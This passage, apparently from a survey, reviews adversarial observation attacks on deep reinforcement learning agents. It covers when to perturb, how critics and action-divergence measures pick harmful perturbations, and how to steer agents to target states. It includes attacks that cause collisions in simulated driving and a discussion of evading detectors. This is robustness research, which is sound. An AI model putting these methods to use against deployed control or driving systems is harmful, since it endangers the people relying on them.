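Sun and colleagues also designed the antagonist attack, which doesn't need a divergence function. The attacker trains a second policy against the frozen victim. At each step, this policy observes the state and outputs a number $p_t$ and an action. If $p_t$ is above 0.5 and the attacker has attacks left, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes that action. The second policy's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns both when to attack and which action to force.

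The table shows how many steps each method had to attack to break the victim. Sun and colleagues also ran Lin and colleagues' strategically timed attack on three of the tasks.

| Task | Critical point | Antagonist | Strategically timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | – | about 80 |
| InvertedPendulum | – | 2 | – |
| Hopper | – | 1 | – |
| HalfCheetah | – | 5 | – |
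| Walker2d | – | 3 | – |

The strategically timed attack is missing from the last four rows because those are MuJoCo tasks with continuous actions. An agent that outputs a torque has no list of action probabilities with a maximum and a minimum, so $c$ is undefined. According to the paper's abstract, the MuJoCo tasks took fewer than five steps, but HalfCheetah took five.

The Atari counts seem to refer to losing one point or one life, not a whole game. Sun and colleagues report that the timed attack's six steps in Pong were 9.0 percent of the total and its five steps in Breakout were 4.5 percent. That implies stretches of about 67 and 111 steps, far shorter than a full game of Pong. At two steps per point, losing Pong by 21 to 0 would take 42 altered observations. Sun and colleagues compare their one or two steps with the 25 percent in Lin and colleagues' study, but the fair comparison is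 with the replication of the timed attack. Looking ahead cut the number of steps from six to two in Pong and from five to two in Breakout, which is a clear gain but a much smaller one than the comparison with 25 percent suggests.

Sun and colleagues also don't report a limit on the size of their perturbations. In Atari, a very small change is usually enough. With a hopper, the attacker has far fewer inputs to adjust, so forcing a particular torque could require a change that anyone monitoring the sensors would notice. The MuJoCo results are best read as measuring how few wrong actions ruin an episode, assuming the attacker can cause them.

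On that reading, the results fit the rules of the tasks. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so one bad action at the right moment can be enough to end it. HalfCheetah took the most steps, and in the standard version of that task the episode doesn't end when the robot falls.

### A strong preference need not mean danger

The widest gap in the table is in TORCS, where the strategically timed attack needed about 80 steps out of 400. Sun and colleagues trained an A3C agent here that chose between seven steering positions, so that $c$ was defined. They found that the critical point attack tended to select steps 105 to 135, when the car was close to a corner, while the strategically timed attack tended to select steps 65 to 95, when the car was on a straight.

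Sun and colleagues explain this through the reward, which grows with the car's speed along the track and shrinks as the car moves off center. The agent can earn more reward on the straight, so it strongly prefers to hold the wheel steady there. But a wrong turn on the straight does little lasting harm, because the car has room on both sides and time to correct. In the corner the car is less stable, and the same mistake can put it off the road.

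A3C's training makes this kind of mismatch likely. It keeps raising the probability of an action that is reliably a little better than the others, so an agent can become almost certain about a choice that hardly matters. A large $c$ then reflects how consistent the advantage was as well as how big. A DQN agent's $c$ is less prone to this problem because it comes from estimated returns, but it still depends on how well the network has estimated the value of bad actions, which a trained agent rarely takes.

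In Pong and Breakout, the two measures rose and fell at similar times. A strong preference in those games usually coincides with an approaching ball, which may be why the simple rule worked so well for Lin and colleagues.

### What the forecast costs the attacker

The critical point attack depends on extensive data and inside knowledge for its precision. Sun and colleagues trained the predictors on about 20 million frames sampled from the victim's own training. For the Atari games, the predictor forecast the contents of the game's memory, where the ball's position is stored as a number, instead of the screen. An outsider attacking a real machine would have neither the training data nor such a convenient description of the state.

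The attacker also needs a divergence function to measure danger. Sun and colleagues first tried using the game's reward, but the predicted rewards became inaccurate as the forecast grew longer. They therefore wrote a function for each task, which requires already knowing what failure looks like. The attacker must also tune the threshold $\Delta$ by testing values on the victim. The attack worked well with $\Delta$ between 9 and 56 in Pong, between 23 and 43 in Breakout, and at about 0.82 in TORCS, where the search covered 2,000 episodes.

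Long attacks are also infeasible, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the attack's length. With 200 steering angles, a five-step attack would require comparing 320 billion sequences.

The antagonist attack doesn't need the predictor or the divergence function, and its MuJoCo versions trained on 8 million frames. But the attacker has to play against the victim throughout training, and the attack needed one more step than the critical point attack in both Atari games. It seems hard to time attacks well without some knowledge of what will happen next. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the related criticism that most early attacks, including the strategically timed attack, usually don't infer how the environment behaves, so they may miss the worst action.

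### Timed attacks on driving agents

Most recent work on timing adapts the antagonist attack to simulated traffic. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) objected to the hand-tuned thresholds and danger measures in earlier methods. They also argued that lowering a driving agent's reward is the wrong goal, since it may only make the ride jerky. Their attacker receives a reward only for causing a safety violation such as a collision. It observes the traffic, the car's next action, and the number of attacks it has left.

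The test was an unprotected left turn, where the dangerous part lasts only a few seconds. In most traffic conditions, the attacker caused collisions in more than 90 percent of episodes with about three perturbed observations. Fan and colleagues report that this made it at least 130 percent more efficient than an attack without a limit, but the figure depends heavily on their definition of efficiency, which favors few attacks by design. They multiply the collision rate by $e^{-\omega n}$, where $n$ is the average number of attacks. With $\omega$ set to 0.05, as in their follow-up study, an attack that always causes a collision but uses 30 steps scores 0.22, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time with three steps scores 0.77.

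A tight limit also makes the attacker harder to train. An untrained attacker uses its few perturbations almost at random, so it rarely causes a collision and has little to learn from. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, addressed this by first training a guide policy to imitate successful attacks from earlier experiments. The new attacker's policy starts close to the guide and relies on it less as its own results improve.

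The attacker could perturb the agent's input up to four times per episode, with an epsilon of 0.05. The agents were trained with PPO, SAC and TD3 (a successor of DDPG). The guided attack raised their collision rate from at most 2 percent of episodes to between 56 and 83 percent, using about three perturbations per episode on average. The guide helped most against the TD3 agent on the left turn, where it raised the collision rate from 39 to 81 percent and reduced the spread between training runs from 23 percentage points to less than 1. Against the TD3 agent merging onto a highway, the guided attacker did worse than the unguided one, causing collisions in 56 percent of episodes compared with 66 percent.

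An attack on few steps is not always sparse. Episodes in that study last at most 30 steps, so three attacks cover at least a tenth of an episode, about the same attack rate as in Kos and Song's Pong experiment.

*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) changed what the attacker does to the observation. The attacker replaces either the car's camera image or its numerical data on speed and route with the version from ten steps earlier. Both inputs are genuine readings, but they no longer describe the same moment. A trained attacker decides when to do this and which input to replace, up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps.

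Without an attack, a PPO driver in dense traffic in the CARLA driving simulator collided in 6.8 percent of episodes. At random moments, delaying one random input gave a rate of 4.0 percent, and delaying both inputs gave 12.0 percent. An attacker that learned to choose both the input and the moment reached 35.6 percent with about 24 delays per episode, fewer than either random attack used. Random delays did little harm even on more than half the steps, which is good evidence that this kind of attack depends on well-chosen moments. Xiong and Chang didn't test the two choices separately, however, so part of the gain may come from choosing the right input.

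The advantage also varies with the victim. Against a SAC driver, the trained delays caused collisions in 18.2 percent of episodes, compared with 16.8 percent for a rival attacker that also learned its timing but used PGD perturbations. Against a driver trained to withstand worst-case observations, the rival caused collisions in 32.2 percent of episodes and the trained delays in 18.6 percent. Against a driver built on a vision-language model, the trained delays caused collisions in 62 percent of episodes, while no other attack exceeded 2 percent.

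### When waiting gains nothing

In all of these tasks, the victim is more vulnerable at some moments than at others. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, studied machines for which this is less clear: a simulated pendulum, CartPole and a two-dimensional quadrotor. Their attacker jams the channel that carries commands to the motors instead of altering observations, so the motors keep repeating the last command they received. The attacker, a DQN, decides at each opportunity whether to jam and for how long, and is penalized for jamming time.

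For a machine that falls over when nobody controls it, there is a simple argument against spreading the attack out. Let $V$ measure how far the machine is from its balance point, as a weighted sum of squared deviations, and let $G$ be the largest factor by which the deviation can grow in one jammed time step. In a linear approximation, $N$ jammed steps can raise $V$ from its starting value $V_0$ to at most $V_0G^{2N}$. Every command that gets through shrinks $V$ again. For a fixed number of jammed steps, the bound is therefore highest when they form one unbroken block. It also gives a minimum number of jammed steps for a crash:

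$$N \ge \frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G},$$

where $V_{\text{crit}}$ is the value at which the machine can leave the safe region. For the pendulum, $G$ is 1.22 and $V$ has to grow about 27-fold, so no attack can succeed in fewer than nine steps. In simulation, a single block had to last 30 steps to cause a crash in 95 percent of episodes.

Haroon and colleagues first attacked a standard linear controller, which sends a command at every time step. On the pendulum and CartPole, waiting gave no advantage, and the trained attacker jammed continuously from the start until the crash. To succeed 95 percent of the time, it needed 34 jammed steps on the pendulum and 35 on CartPole, while an untrained jammer that started at the first step needed 30 on each.

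On the quadrotor, the trained attacker needed 31 jammed steps, while the untrained block caused crashes in only 91 percent of episodes even with 80 jammed steps. The trained attacker typically waited one time step, then split its jamming into 1.8 blocks on average. Haroon and colleagues attribute the gain to the quadrotor's three ways of failing: tilting too far, drifting sideways or leaving its height range. The gain may also come from the jammer's control over which command the motors repeat. By letting one command through, the jammer can replace a harmless command with a strong correction that becomes dangerous when the motors hold it too long.

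The results differed again for controllers that learn how long to wait between commands. Against one such controller on CartPole, the trained attacker idled for about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then jammed until the crash. It needed 0.40 seconds of jamming on average, compared with 0.61 for a jammer that acted in regular bursts and 0.91 for one that acted whenever a one-step forecast showed the pole getting less stable. In two of the quadrotor tests, however, the regular bursts needed less jamming than the trained attack, at about 0.6 seconds against more than 1.

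Choosing when to attack therefore seems to help the attacker when the victim's vulnerability changes over the episode, as it does in Pong, where the ball approaches and moves away, and on a road with corners. By contrast, a pendulum near its balance point under constant control is about equally vulnerable at every moment. The jamming results apply to observation attacks only by analogy, since a jammer can freeze a command but can't choose a harmful one.

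### Planned timing against a team

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also uses forecasting, this time to attack teams of units in battles in the video game StarCraft II. The attacker replaces the units' actions and leaves their observations unchanged. It first forces one randomly chosen unit to take the action with the lowest value for the team. During the next three steps, it does the same to the units it predicts will change their behavior most in response, such as those that would move in to help.

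To decide when to begin, the attacker uses a transformer network trained to forecast the battle. For each of the next 20 possible starting steps, it estimates how much a full four-step attack would lower the team's Q-value. A softmax over these 20 estimates gives the probability of starting now. If all the estimates are equal, the probability is 1 in 20, and it rises as the estimate for starting now increases relative to the others. The method resembles the critical point attack, but uses a learned Q-value instead of a hand-written measure of danger.

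Lee and colleagues tested it on a team trained with QMIX, a common method for cooperative agents, which won 98.7 percent of its battles on six maps without an attack. An attack that chose its steps, units and actions at random lowered this to 78.6 percent, and the planned attack to 39.4 percent. The effect varied widely between maps, and the team still won 84 percent of battles on one but only about 10 percent on another.

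Timing accounts for only part of the gap between 78.6 and 39.4, since the planned attack also chooses its targets and actions. Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of timing on two maps by choosing the starting steps at random and keeping everything else the same, including the total number of attacks. The randomly timed version did less damage. Few studies of timing include such a direct control.

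### Whether fewer attacked steps are harder to detect

Stealth is the usual reason for attacking rarely. Lin and colleagues gave it as a reason to avoid the uniform attack, and Sun and colleagues wrote that an agent can easily detect and correct perturbations at too many steps, but neither group ran a detector. Fan and colleagues' case in *Less is More* also rests on argument, and neither Xiong and Chang nor Haroon and colleagues measured detection. Researchers in this line of work have used the number of attacked steps as a proxy for stealth without testing whether attacks on fewer steps are harder to detect.

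Whether attacking only rarely helps an attacker avoid detection depends on the detector. Suppose a detector examines each observation separately and catches a perturbed one with probability $q$. If its errors are independent, it catches at least one of $k$ perturbed observations with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. Altering fewer observations then helps a great deal against a weak detector. With $q = 0.1$, an attacker who alters two observations is caught 19 percent of the time, and one who alters 25 is caught 93 percent of the time.

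Published detectors can be much better than that. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) reports that its detector missed fewer than 4 percent of perturbed observations in most of its tests. At a miss rate of 4 percent, even an attacker who alters a single observation is caught 96 percent of the time, so altering fewer observations gains the attacker little. A detector may do worse on kinds of perturbation it was not trained on.

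A defender who has to tolerate occasional false alarms will struggle to detect an attack on only one or two steps. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of clean observations, an episode of 1,000 steps produces about 10 false alarms, give or take three. Two more alarms would pass unnoticed, but an attack on 250 steps would be obvious.

Another kind of detector, from *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017), predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, then checks whether the agent would act differently on the predicted frame than on the one it received. The paper reports reliable detection even when the attacker perturbs many frames in a row, which corrupts the frames used for prediction. A sparse attack should be easier to detect because it leaves those earlier frames clean, which should make the prediction more accurate.

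Some researchers define stealth statistically instead of by the number of steps attacked. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) studies attacks on actions and measures how far they shift the statistics of the system's behavior, so the attacker can trade damage against that shift. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) applies a similar idea to observations and tests it with trained detectors and with people. Its attacks aim to produce whole sequences of observations that look normal, and they can remain undetectable even when the changes are large. An attacker who alters every frame consistently may therefore be harder to detect than one who alters a single frame so that it doesn't fit with the frames around it.

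Sparse attacks are also easier to recover from once a detector has flagged them. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that an agent can skip a suspicious observation if it doesn't have to act on every one. Skipping two frames of Pong does almost no harm, but skipping all of them would leave the agent with no observations. A defender also knows the agent's preferences at least as well as the attacker does, so it could compute $c$ itself and check observations most carefully when $c$ is high.

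## Experiments that use value estimates to choose the perturbation

After choosing when to attack, an attacker must still decide which action to cause. The attacks in this section use value estimates to choose the perturbation, looking for the one whose resulting action reduces the agent's return the most. Huang and colleagues instead pushed the agent away from its preferred action, and Lin and colleagues pushed it toward its least preferred one. Kos and Song used a value estimate only to decide when to attack.

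### Why a wrong action is a poor target

Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, points out that actions have only Q-values, which can differ by a little or a lot, rather than labels marking them right or wrong.

Suppose a DQN agent has three actions with Q-values of 5, 4.9 and 0. Switching it from the first action to the second counts as an error but lowers the Q-value by only 0.1, while switching it to the third lowers it by 5. The loss that Huang and colleagues used favors the smaller error because its softmax gives the second action about 134 times as much weight as the third.

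Counting errors makes even less sense with continuous actions, because almost any perturbation changes the action, if only from a torque of 0.50 to 0.51. The attacker needs to know how much a given change will reduce the agent's reward, which depends on the situation. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent in open terrain can lose nearly all the information in its observation and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible.

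### The critic attack

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik and colleagues defined the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q-value. For agents with discrete actions, their attacker tries to make that action, $a_w$, as probable as possible:

$$\min_\delta\; -\log \pi(a_w \mid s+\delta).$$

For a DQN agent, whose probabilities come from a softmax over Q-values, $a_w$ is also the least probable action, which Lin and colleagues had already targeted. The main novelty is in the search, which checks every candidate against the Q-values of the true state. The simplest version works as follows:

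1. Add random noise to the observation many times, to get a set of candidates.
2. Work out which action the agent would take on each candidate.
3. Look up the Q-value of that action in the true state.
4. Show the agent the candidate with the lowest value.

A gradient-based version replaces the random noise with steps of random length in the direction that most increases the probability of $a_w$, then checks the candidates in the same way.

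Pattanaik and colleagues tested the attacks on cart-pole and on mountain car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The victims used double DQN, a variant of DQN that overestimates Q-values less. The gradient-based search did the most damage. A version that took the same number of gradient steps but used the endpoint without checking any candidates did less damage than random sampling. In these tasks, checking the candidates seems to have mattered more than having a good direction. That is unlikely to hold for Atari, because random candidates can cover the allowed region well when the observation has two or four numbers but not when it has 28,224.

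For continuous actions, the attacker minimizes the critic's estimate directly:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} Q\big(s,\pi(s+\delta)\big).$$

Pattanaik and colleagues described this version for DDPG but reported attack results only for the two tasks with discrete actions. Their gradient also mistakenly let the perturbation change both inputs of $Q$, the state and the action, so the search partly favored observations that would be bad states to be in. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) corrected this by holding the first input at the true state and following only the perturbation's effect on the action.

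### Why the training critic can mislead

Zhang and colleagues objected that the attack depends on the quality of its critic. If the critic has learned poor values, or if its estimates change sharply with small changes in the action, its gradient can point the attacker in a useless direction. The trained agent doesn't need the critic to act, so a weak critic could make a fragile agent look robust.

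Some agents, such as those trained with PPO and TRPO, have no suitable critic because they learn the value of a state, $V(s)$, but not the value of an action. An attacker can look for an observation with a low $V$, but this only makes the agent act as if it were in a bad state. If a hopper receives an observation in which it seems to be tipping over, it might respond with a cautious movement that does no harm.

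Even an exact Q-value gives the expected return only if the agent acts normally after the current step, but an attacker who alters every observation will interfere again. A slightly bad action may be worth forcing if it leaves a walker where the next perturbation can make it fall. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses this by training a new Q-function on episodes in which the attacker keeps interfering, although its attacker alters the agent's actions instead of its observations.

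### The maximal action difference attack

The first alternative that Zhang and colleagues proposed needs no critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the allowed observation $\hat s$ that changes the agent's behavior the most, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\max_{\hat s}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big).$$

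Their PPO agents draw actions from a bell-shaped distribution whose center $\mu(s)$ depends on the state and whose covariance $\Sigma$ does not. In that case the attacker maximizes

$$\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big).$$

For a DDPG agent, which has no such distribution, they set $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix, and the formula becomes the squared distance between the two actions. This distance is zero at the true observation, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and the search has to start with a random nudge.

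A theorem in the same paper gives an upper limit on the damage in terms of how far the action distribution can move, but this doesn't mean that the largest movement does the most damage.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent controls two motors, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. Perturbation A shifts the action by (0.4, 0), and perturbation B shifts it by (0, 0.1). Let the true loss of return be

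$$0.1x^2 + 10y^2,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the shifts of the first and second motor. A then costs 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016, and B costs 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. B does about six times as much damage. With $\Sigma$ set to the identity, however, the MAD attack compares the squared distances, 0.16 and 0.01, and picks A. An attacker with an accurate critic picks B.

Suppose the critic wrongly uses a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 10 for the second motor. It then estimates a loss of 0.016 from A and 0.005 from B, so the critic attack also picks A and loses its advantage.

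An attack that uses an inaccurate critic can also do less damage than one that uses no critic. Suppose the two motors matter equally, so the true loss is $x^2+y^2$, but the critic still uses the coefficients 0.1 and 10. The true loss is now 0.16 for A and 0.01 for B. The MAD attack selects A, while the critic attack selects B and does one sixteenth of the damage.

The policy itself can contain some information about the consequences of actions. If a PPO agent varies the first motor with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the second with 0.05, the MAD attack divides the squared shifts by 0.16 and 0.0025. Perturbation A then scores 1 and perturbation B scores 4, so the attack picks B. This helps the attacker if the agent has learned to vary its actions less where precision matters.

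Wang took this idea further for discrete actions. Wang's attacker wants to minimize the expected Q-value of the action the agent will take, $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,Q(s,a)$. Suppose the policy is a softmax of the true Q-values with some temperature $\mu$. Then $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a)/\mu$ minus a constant that is the same for every action, and the attacker can get the same perturbation from the policy alone by maximizing

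$$-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

A trained policy may be far from such a softmax. Sun and colleagues found that their driving agent could strongly prefer one action even when taking another would do little lasting harm.

Wang tested this attack on PPO agents in three Atari games alongside two others, one that pushes the agent away from its preferred action and one that pushes it toward its least probable action. All three attacks almost completely disabled ordinary agents, so those results did not show which was strongest. The attacks differed only against agents trained to resist them, where Wang's method did significantly more damage in Space Invaders.

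### The robust Sarsa attack

The second alternative from Zhang and colleagues keeps the critic attack but replaces the critic. The attacker runs the frozen agent, records what happens, and trains a new Q-network on the recordings. The method is named after Sarsa, an older algorithm that learns from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. The network minimizes

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 .$$

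The first sum penalizes the network when its value for an action differs from the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the next action. The second sum penalizes it when its estimate changes sharply within $B(a_i)$, a small region around the action the agent took. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second penalty.

The penalty is needed because the recordings contain little information about other actions. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in a given state, so the network has to estimate from similar states what return another action would have produced. Without the penalty, these estimates can be erratic, and the attacker uses their gradient to choose the perturbation. But if $\lambda$ is too large, the network will assign the same value to all nearby actions. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the network whose attack reduced the agent's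 return the most.

The attack therefore doesn't depend on the training critic, but it still requires a lot of access. The attacker has to observe the agent's rewards and needs the policy's weights to compute how a change in the observation will change the action.

### Results on MuJoCo tasks

DDPG agents allow the fairest comparison because DDPG trains a Q-function that the critic attack can use. The table gives the average returns over 50 episodes that Zhang and colleagues report, and lower returns mean a stronger attack. In InvertedPendulum the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in Reacher it moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target.

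| Task | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 | 1,473 | 187 | 180 | 336 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 3,086 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 | −8.7 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 | 1,828 | 1,301 | 1,564 | 959 |

Each budget is set in standard deviations of the observed quantity, so angles and velocities are on a comparable scale. The budgets vary a lot in severity. On Reacher, the attacker can shift every observed value by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which is a large change.

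Robust Sarsa did the most damage on three tasks and MAD on the other two. The attack using the training critic was never the strongest, but it beat MAD on Hopper and Walker2d and robust Sarsa on Ant and Reacher. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes, which on Walker2d had a standard deviation of more than 1,000 for each of the three attacks. Each row also describes a single agent, the one with the median return under the strongest attack among 11 training runs.

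The attacks differed most on InvertedPendulum, where the agent kept a perfect score under the critic and MAD attacks but collapsed under robust Sarsa with the same budget. MAD may have failed because the action here is a single force. The attack can push that force too far left or right, and it makes whichever change is larger, even if that change helps keep the pole up.

Without the smoothness penalty, the Sarsa attack also left the pendulum agent at 1,000, so training a new critic was not enough by itself. Adding the penalty lowered the agent's score under attack from 700 to 336 on Ant and from 1,362 to 606 on Hopper, made no real difference on Walker2d, and slightly weakened the attack on Reacher. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from keeping the best of several values of $\lambda$, since the version without it has no $\lambda$ to tune.

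Zhang and colleagues also combined the attacks by adding the action difference to the robust Sarsa objective. This lowered the return on Walker2d further, from 959 to 790. However, the combined attack did no damage on InvertedPendulum, and on Hopper it left the agent with a return of 2,056 instead of 606. Rewarding the attacker for large changes in action can evidently lead it to choose less harmful ones.

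The PPO results support the same conclusion. A PPO agent on Walker2d scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 under random noise, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under robust Sarsa. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, MAD did nearly as well as robust Sarsa, reducing the return from 5,271 to 1,140, compared with 1,036 for robust Sarsa. The "critic" attack in these tests left the returns on both tasks almost unchanged because it minimizes $V$, which is the wrong objective, so this result isn't evidence against training critics in general.

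### Use as baselines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use all three attacks, often as baselines for new methods. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its attack, which generates altered images with a diffusion model, outperforms MAD against a PPO agent on a simulated highway. It used PGD as the baseline for Pong, on the grounds that MAD doesn't apply to discrete actions. But the KL divergence works for any stochastic policy, and *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents with learned world models, includes a discrete version of MAD.

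The procedure printed in *CIVA* starts with a perturbation of zero, where the gradient of the KL divergence is also zero, so following it exactly would return the original image unchanged. The actual code may well include a random start, but the detail matters because a weak implementation of a baseline makes the methods compared with it look better.

A better measure of action difference can still strengthen an attack. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Bhattacharyya distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. In three robot navigation tasks, its attack reduced the reward by 22 percent more on average than the best baseline.

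An attacker that uses critics can choose what counts as harm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies teams that have separate critics for reward and for safety costs. One of its baselines chooses the perturbation that maximizes predicted safety cost. Another maximizes predicted reward, since an agent that pursues reward too eagerly may violate its safety limits. MAD can't distinguish between these kinds of harm. Schott and colleagues used a one-step version of the corrected critic attack to train and test agents on HalfCheetah.

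Robust Sarsa has become part of much larger test suites. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each defense on each task with 2,328 attackers. Of these, 432 use robust Sarsa and the rest are trained by reinforcement learning. Each robust Sarsa attacker took about 24 minutes of processor time, compared with 28 and 43 minutes for the two trained kinds. The study also used 40 robust Sarsa attackers as a low-compute first screen to discard weak agents. Running hundreds of versions is a sensible precaution because a single badly tuned critic could make a vulnerable agent look safe.

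The benchmark library from Mohan and colleagues lacks this precaution and offers only FGSM, PGD and JSMA. A test with these three alone could miss the kind of weakness that robust Sarsa exposed in the pendulum agent.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) provides a direct comparison on Ant with SAC agents and a budget of 0.15. An ordinary agent's return fell from 6,583 to about zero or slightly below under MAD, the critic attack and robust Sarsa. Random noise alone reduced it to 996, so the budget was too generous to rank the three attacks. Three agents trained to resist attack give more information:

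| Agent | No attack | MAD | Critic | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALT-EPS | 6,332 | 5,019 | 1,487 | 3,356 |
| VALT-EPS, simplified training | 6,204 | 6,296 | 3,462 | 1,538 |
| VALT-SOFT | 6,719 | 5,287 | 2,757 | 3,088 |

The training critic was a better guide than the new one for two of the three agents, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues' objection would suggest. This may be because SAC learns better critics than DDPG did in 2020. Neither critic was reliably stronger, so it seems safest to try both.

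Attacks using either critic did much more damage than MAD to all three agents. The VALT-EPS agent kept 79 percent of its return under MAD but only 23 percent under the critic attack, so testing with MAD alone would have made it seem far more robust than it was. Both attacks had the same budget, so the difference came from which errors the attacker chose to cause. How much an error reduces return depends more on its consequences than on how far it moves the action.

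## Experiments that steer the agent to a chosen state or behaviour

An attacker may want something more specific than a low return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who slows a self-driving car at one crossing to cause congestion. The car has no accident, so its return might barely fall. An attacker who only minimizes return would have no reason to look for this behavior, and a defender who monitors only the return might miss it.

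In an enchanting attack, the attacker picks a target state and tries to lead the victim there by any route. In a behavior-targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the victim act like another policy for the whole episode. In both, the attacker must work out which actions serve the goal and then make the victim take them.

### The enchanting attack step by step

Lin and colleagues introduced the enchanting attack alongside the strategically timed attack. In the enchanting attack, the attacker tries to move the agent from state $s_t$ to a chosen state $s_g$ after $H$ steps. The attacker first plans as if it controlled the agent directly, then uses perturbations to make the agent carry out the plan.

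To plan, the attacker has to predict what a sequence of actions will lead to. Lin and colleagues trained a video prediction network $M$ for this. It takes the current state and a sequence of actions $A_{t:t+H}$ and generates the frame that should appear at the end:

$$s^M_{t+H}=M(s_t,A_{t:t+H}).$$

The attacker trains a frame-prediction network on recordings of the game, without any information about the victim. The attacker then scores each action sequence by the $\ell_2$ distance between the predicted frame and a picture of the target state.

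With six actions and 40 steps there are about $1.3\times10^{31}$ sequences, far too many to try. Lin and colleagues therefore used the cross-entropy method, which samples sequences at random and gradually concentrates on the promising ones:

1. For each future step, assign a probability to every action, and draw 2,000 action sequences from these probabilities.
2. Predict the final frame for each sequence and rank the sequences by their distance from the target.
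3. Keep the best 400 and refit the probabilities to them. If 300 of the 400 have "left" as their third action, the next round draws "left" at that step with a probability of 0.75.
4. After five rounds, choose the sequence whose predicted final frame is closest to the target.
5. Perturb the current observation with the Carlini-Wagner method, so that the victim takes the first action in that sequence.
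6. Let the game advance by one step, then plan again from the new state.

Replanning lets the attacker recover when a perturbation fails or the game departs from the prediction, but it takes a lot of computation because every step requires 10,000 predicted futures. If the horizon starts at 40 and shrinks by one each step, a single attack requires about 8.2 million predicted frames. In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) criticized the resources the video model requires and the slow Carlini-Wagner search. Sun and colleagues' critical point attack also looks ahead, but only two or three steps.

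### What the enchanting test measured

Lin and colleagues generated targets at random to avoid choosing convenient ones by hand. They let the agent play to some point, saved the game, and used the state reached after $H$ random actions as the target. They then restored the saved game, ran the attack for $H$ steps, and compared the final frame with the target frame. Generating targets this way guarantees that some sequence of actions leads to the target, provided the game responds the same way the second time.

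The experiment used the same five Atari games as the timing experiment, with ten starting points spread over an episode and horizons from 1 to 120 steps. For horizons under 40 steps, which is less than three seconds of play at 15 decisions a second, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model was less accurate.

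The small number of trials is a weakness. If Lin and colleagues ran one trial from each starting point, each success rate is based on ten trials. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

An attack counted as successful if the final frame was within a "normalized" Euclidean distance of 1 from the target frame. The normalizing constant was based on the image resolution, but the description doesn't give its exact value or the brightness scale, and the strictness of the test depends on both. For an 84 by 84 greyscale frame with brightness from 0 to 255, dividing the distance by 84, the square root of the number of pixels, would make the test very strict, since a frame would fail if a single pixel differed by more than 84 levels. If the distance were divided by all 7,056 pixels instead, a frame could differ from the target by 84 levels at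 every pixel and still pass. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, any two frames would pass under either divisor. The attack failed in some trials, which suggests that the strict version was used.

Two states can differ even if their frames match perfectly. In Pong, the agent could match a target frame while the ball is traveling in the wrong direction.

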